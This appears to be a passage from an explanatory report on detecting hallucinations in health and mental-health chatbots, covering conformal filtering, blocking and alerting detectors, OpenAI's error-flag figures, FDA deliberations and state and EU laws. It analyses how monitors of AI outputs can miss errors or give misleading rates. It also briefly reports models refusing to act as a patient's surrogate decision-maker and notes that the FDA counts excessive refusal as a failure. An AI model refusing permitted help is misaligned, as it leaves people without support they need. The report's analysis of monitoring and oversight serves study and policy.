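The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration answers and the new answer are like random draws from the same pool. The guarantee is also only an average over that pool. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's conversations are about everyday complaints and 10% are about severe distress. After filtering, 15% of the everyday answers and 65% of the distress answers still contain a false claim. The overall rate is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 65% = 20%, so the company meets its target even though most of the distress answers contain a false claim.

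If distress then rises to 40% of conversations, the overall rate becomes 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 65% = 35%. The filter works as well as before within each group, but the 20% guarantee no longer holds. A new topic or a new model could also break the guarantee. Chen and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the guarantee failed when the data changed or when they added distracting material, and concluded that calibration data must closely match live use.

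Researchers are trying to fix these problems. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method meant to handle changes of subject. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an adaptive method, but its basic guarantee still holds only on average. A company could also calibrate separately for conversations involving distress, if it could recognise them reliably and collect enough labelled answers.

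A conformal guarantee also depends on what the labellers count as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and counted subjective claims as correct. Under that rule, a filter could keep "You're a wonderful sister" and still meet its target. "Your sister resents you" would count as correct if the labellers called it subjective and as an error if they called it unverifiable. The guarantee holds with either label, so it can't be used to decide which one is right.

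## How is detection used today, and who considers it good enough?

A conformal filter deletes doubtful claims before anyone reads them, which is the most demanding way to use a detector. A company can also use a detector to alert a person, or to count errors after conversations have ended. These uses need different speeds and kinds of accuracy, so a detector that works well for counting errors may be useless for filtering out doubtful claims.

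### Blocking, alerting and counting

Limbic's AI voice agent, Unpacked, does all three. It gives cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) by phone to Medicare patients with depression. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) describes its design, drawing on Limbic's study in *Nature Medicine*. Unpacked's detectors check for unsafe or clinically unsuitable replies rather than hallucinations as such, but the practical demands are much the same.

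Unpacked checks every draft reply before the patient hears it, and a phone call leaves very little time for this. Artsi and colleagues warn that reasoning models and agents can take 5 to 10 seconds to respond, which is too slow for high-volume tasks. They describe using a small classifier for routine requests as emerging best practice, and Limbic's checks include small classifiers and decision trees.

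A detector that blocks replies also needs high recall, because nobody else sees the reply before the patient does. Limbic's detector for replies that are harmful or break medical-device rules had an F1 of 0.73 on 1,400 examples, some of which Limbic may also have used to tune it. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss 27% of the bad replies. That would be weak as the only safeguard, but Unpacked also screens the patient's messages and tightly restricts the model's instructions. False alarms do less harm if the system can write another draft, because the patient then waits a few more seconds instead of getting no answer.

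When the screening finds signs of risk, Unpacked alerts a supervising clinician, who can take over. Alerts can be slower than blocking, but they must be precise enough that people keep reading them. At a meeting of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned that people often ignore frequent alerts (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025).

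Recall matters most when people see only what the detector flags. In a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, staff read every message in near real time, so they could catch a crisis that the risk classifier had missed. A large consumer service can't read every message. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Flagging even one in a thousand would produce millions of alerts a week, more than the roughly 700,000 example responses that the physicians working with OpenAI have reviewed in total.

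Speed hardly matters when a detector is used to count errors after conversations have ended, and a few wrong verdicts do little harm if its error rates are known and stable. Limbic had a language model score 19,674 past conversations on a scale that experts use to assess human CBT therapists. Its researchers first compared the model's scores with clinicians' scores from a trial, and clinicians also scored 128 transcripts independently. This is a sensible way to validate the model's scoring, but the scale measures therapeutic skill, so a skilful session containing an invented fact could still score well.

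### What a 71% fall in flags means

OpenAI uses automated monitors to count possible factual errors in live health conversations. In June 2026, it reported that the share of responses flagged for at least one possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. It had released GPT-5.5 Instant to all users in May, so a better model is a likely reason for the drop.

The announcement gives neither the starting rate nor the monitors' accuracy. A 71% fall could take the flag rate from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. Out of a billion responses, 29 million would still be flagged in the first case and 2.9 million in the second.

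Even the flag rate wouldn't show the true error rate, because a monitor misses some errors and flags some correct responses. In each of these made-up cases, the flag rate falls 71%, from 5% to 1.45%.

| The monitor's accuracy | Responses with an error, before | Responses with an error, after | Real fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 50% of errors, no false alarms | 10% | 2.9% | 71% |
| Catches 80% of errors, wrongly flags 1% of sound responses | 5.1% | 0.6% | 89% |
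| Catches 80% of the old model's errors but 40% of the new model's, no false alarms | 6.3% | 3.6% | 42% |

The last case is plausible because a better chatbot may make subtler errors, or errors that the monitor shares. The flag rate could also fall because responses became shorter and contained fewer claims, or because people asked easier questions. Still, 71% is a large drop for these effects to explain alone. If there were no false alarms and the chatbot hadn't improved, the monitors' recall would have had to fall by 71% in two months. Some real improvement seems very likely, but the figure doesn't measure how many false answers people still receive, or how many of those the monitors miss.

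### Answers that beat a physician's

The optimistic case rests more on better answers from models than on better detectors. OpenAI asked physicians to write responses to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing the physicians' with those from models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness. It also found fewer cases where the model missed a warning sign or failed to ask for information it needed.

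Doctors aren't checked with hallucination detectors, so it is fair to ask why a chatbot should need one if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Nicholas Jacobson made a related point when he presented Therabot to the FDA's advisers. He cautioned against expecting perfection and compared these systems to self-driving cars, which are judged against human performance.

The comparison is good evidence that the model writes better answers than doctors do under these conditions. It is weaker evidence about hallucinations, because OpenAI doesn't report how often the model's or the doctors' answers contained false statements, and reviewers can miss false statements that sound plausible. Doctors answering in writing also can't examine the patient, as they could in a clinic. An error that a popular chatbot repeats can reach everyone who asks the question, which is many more people than one doctor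 treats.

Limbic's trial offers some support for adding checks to a model. The researchers randomly assigned 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry to one session with a human CBT therapist, a plain language model, or the same model with Limbic's checks and instructions. Clinicians who didn't know which was which gave the version with checks an average score of 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the plain model. They also rated it above the human therapists. But the checks were combined with clinical instructions that shaped each reply, so the result doesn't show how much the detectors contributed. The participants had reported no risk of self-harm, and the trial didn't measure whether patients got better over a course of treatment.

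### What the FDA's advisers wanted

In November 2025, the FDA asked its advisory committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression. The committee thought the chatbot could widen access to therapy, but listed missed signs of harm and hallucinated advice among the substantial risks. It wanted companies to report false-negative rates for safety events, begin testing under clinicians' supervision and keep monitoring after release. The published summaries give no maximum for the false-negative rate.

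Committee members were more worried about versions that people could buy without a prescription or versions that would diagnose depression on their own. When FDA staff asked about prescribing a chatbot to depressed children, the committee was silent at first. Law360 quotes the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt: "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say."

Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the committee that many mental-health chatbots reach consumers directly, without regulation, and vary in quality. She called for stronger evidence before and after release, and for a public list of the tools that the FDA has cleared. Trainum, speaking for the psychiatrists' association, went further and said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental-health treatment. That is debatable, since Jacobson reported a randomised trial in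 which Therabot users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved. But the trial tested the chatbot with staff reading every message, so it also supports Trainum's call for human oversight.

Researchers who study hallucinations in medicine mostly want detectors to support professionals. Heydari and Alavi treat automated checks as one safeguard alongside human oversight and training in how to question an AI's answers. They argue that nobody should base a clinical decision on a model's answer without independent validation. Obeso and colleagues, who built some of the most accurate probes, were also cautious about using them in production.

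Bhatt limited the meeting to products intended to diagnose or treat mental-health conditions, which excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT. So the committee's advice does not directly cover the services that most people use.

### What the FDA did next

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the ten areas in which the FDA's paper proposes testing a device. One is calibration, where false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Another is emergencies, where sending too many people to hospital would count against a device, as would sending too few. A language model could grade the answers if it were independent of both the device's manufacturer and the company that built the underlying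 model, a condition that OpenAI's use of o3 to grade its own models would not meet.

The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including clinicians' reviews of sampled conversations. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen had argued at the November meeting that companies should instead deal with changes in a model's behaviour before authorisation, because he thought the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later.

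Innolitics is right that no test before release can cover everything users might say. But trading such tests for monitoring is only as good as the monitoring. A regulator would learn too little from a flag rate if the monitor's accuracy is unknown, as it is for the monitor behind OpenAI's 71%.

The FDA has not yet settled any of this. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that it is not guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA paper doesn't discuss how companies should set the requirements behind their pass marks, which she thinks should have come first. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimates that formal policy could be months or years away. Reuter (2026) reports in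 *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments by November.

Some products are already in use. Through a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA lets Limbic offer Unpacked without prior authorisation while the company collects performance data. In September, the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. Innolitics counts one, UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. In UpDoc, a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the treatment. A hallucination could still mislead the patient, but it shouldn't change the protocol.

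### What the law requires

No law in this table requires a company to detect hallucinations, and none sets a minimum accuracy for health answers.

| Law | Main duties for sensitive conversations |
|---|---|
| California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | Tell users that they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. Keep and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm that includes referral to crisis services. |
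| California's health-credential law (AB 489) | Don't let an AI system imply that it holds a health-care licence or that a licensed person is giving the advice. |
| Illinois's therapy law (HB 1806) | Don't offer therapy by AI. Licensed professionals may use AI for support, but must review and approve any treatment recommendation it produces. |
| EU AI Act | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state what it is. |

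AB 489 comes closest to banning a particular hallucination. It targets claims like the reply that began "As a licensed mental health professional", but lets companies decide how to prevent or find such claims. SB 243 in practice requires some way to recognise a suicidal user, which is a different task from recognising a false reply.

The EU is phasing in a set of duties that includes an accuracy rule for many AI medical devices. The rule sets no accuracy figure, so manufacturers have to justify their own. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it about their health. Illinois relies on professionals' judgement instead of a score. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* reports that other states have also passed laws that stop chatbots from offering mental-health care or making therapeutic decisions.

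### What services rely on instead

Many services try to avoid hallucinations by having the model answer from approved text. In a test with 150 questions, a urology system of this kind described by Heydari and Alavi gave better answers than a plain model in 88.5% of cases. A model with 8 billion parameters that used retrieval also beat a model with 70 billion that didn't. The system declined to answer a question about "Aadhises", a disease that doesn't exist, which is encouraging, but one invented disease is a very small test. Retrieval also doesn't guarantee that the model reports its sources correctly, as Fan and colleagues found with models that could search the web.

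A service can do some tasks without a language model. Artsi and colleagues cite a comparison on real patients' medication lists in which the standard method found 280 clinically relevant drug interactions and GPT-4 found 80. GPT-4 is old, and a newer model would probably do better. But a database of known interactions can't make up an interaction, and people can correct its errors.

Declining to answer can prevent many wrong answers but also lose some correct ones, as happened with the consistency check by Kalai and colleagues. Models also decline some decisions because of what is at stake. In a study that Artsi and colleagues describe, four of five models refused outright to act as a patient's surrogate decision-maker, and the fifth deflected the request. But refusing can leave a person without help, and the FDA's discussion paper describes excessive refusal as a failure.

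Fixed crisis messages can't contain a hallucination if people write and check them in advance, but something has to trigger them. Limbic's detector for suicidal thoughts and risk of abuse to others had an F1 of 0.69 on 2,626 messages, so if its precision and recall were equal, it would miss 31% of the messages that should have triggered a response. In FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the agency's advisers suggested a partial solution, a button that connects the user to further support with a single tap. This works without a detector, but only if the user is willing to press the button. None of this measures whether a fixed message helps the person who receives it. Limbic also reduces the risk by excluding patients with suicidal thoughts, though this protects the service more than those patients.

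Most companies that commented before the November meeting wanted a crisis to end with some form of human support, according to The Hemingway Report. Human review is probably the best of these safeguards when the reviewer has enough time and knowledge, but reviewers have many errors to catch. In a study that Artsi and colleagues cite, only 33% of GPT-4's discharge summaries for 100 emergency visits were free of errors, and 42% contained a hallucination. Such errors are hard to spot on a busy ward.

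Companies could also comply with a rule on human review while having too few reviewers. A member of the FDA's committee raised this problem. Chase Chick, whose company has licensed counsellors step in when a conversation causes concern, replied that regulators must require enough licensed staff for the number of users. No such rule covers a general chatbot, where the only reviewer is usually the person who asked the question. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry greater risk than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an answer is reliable.
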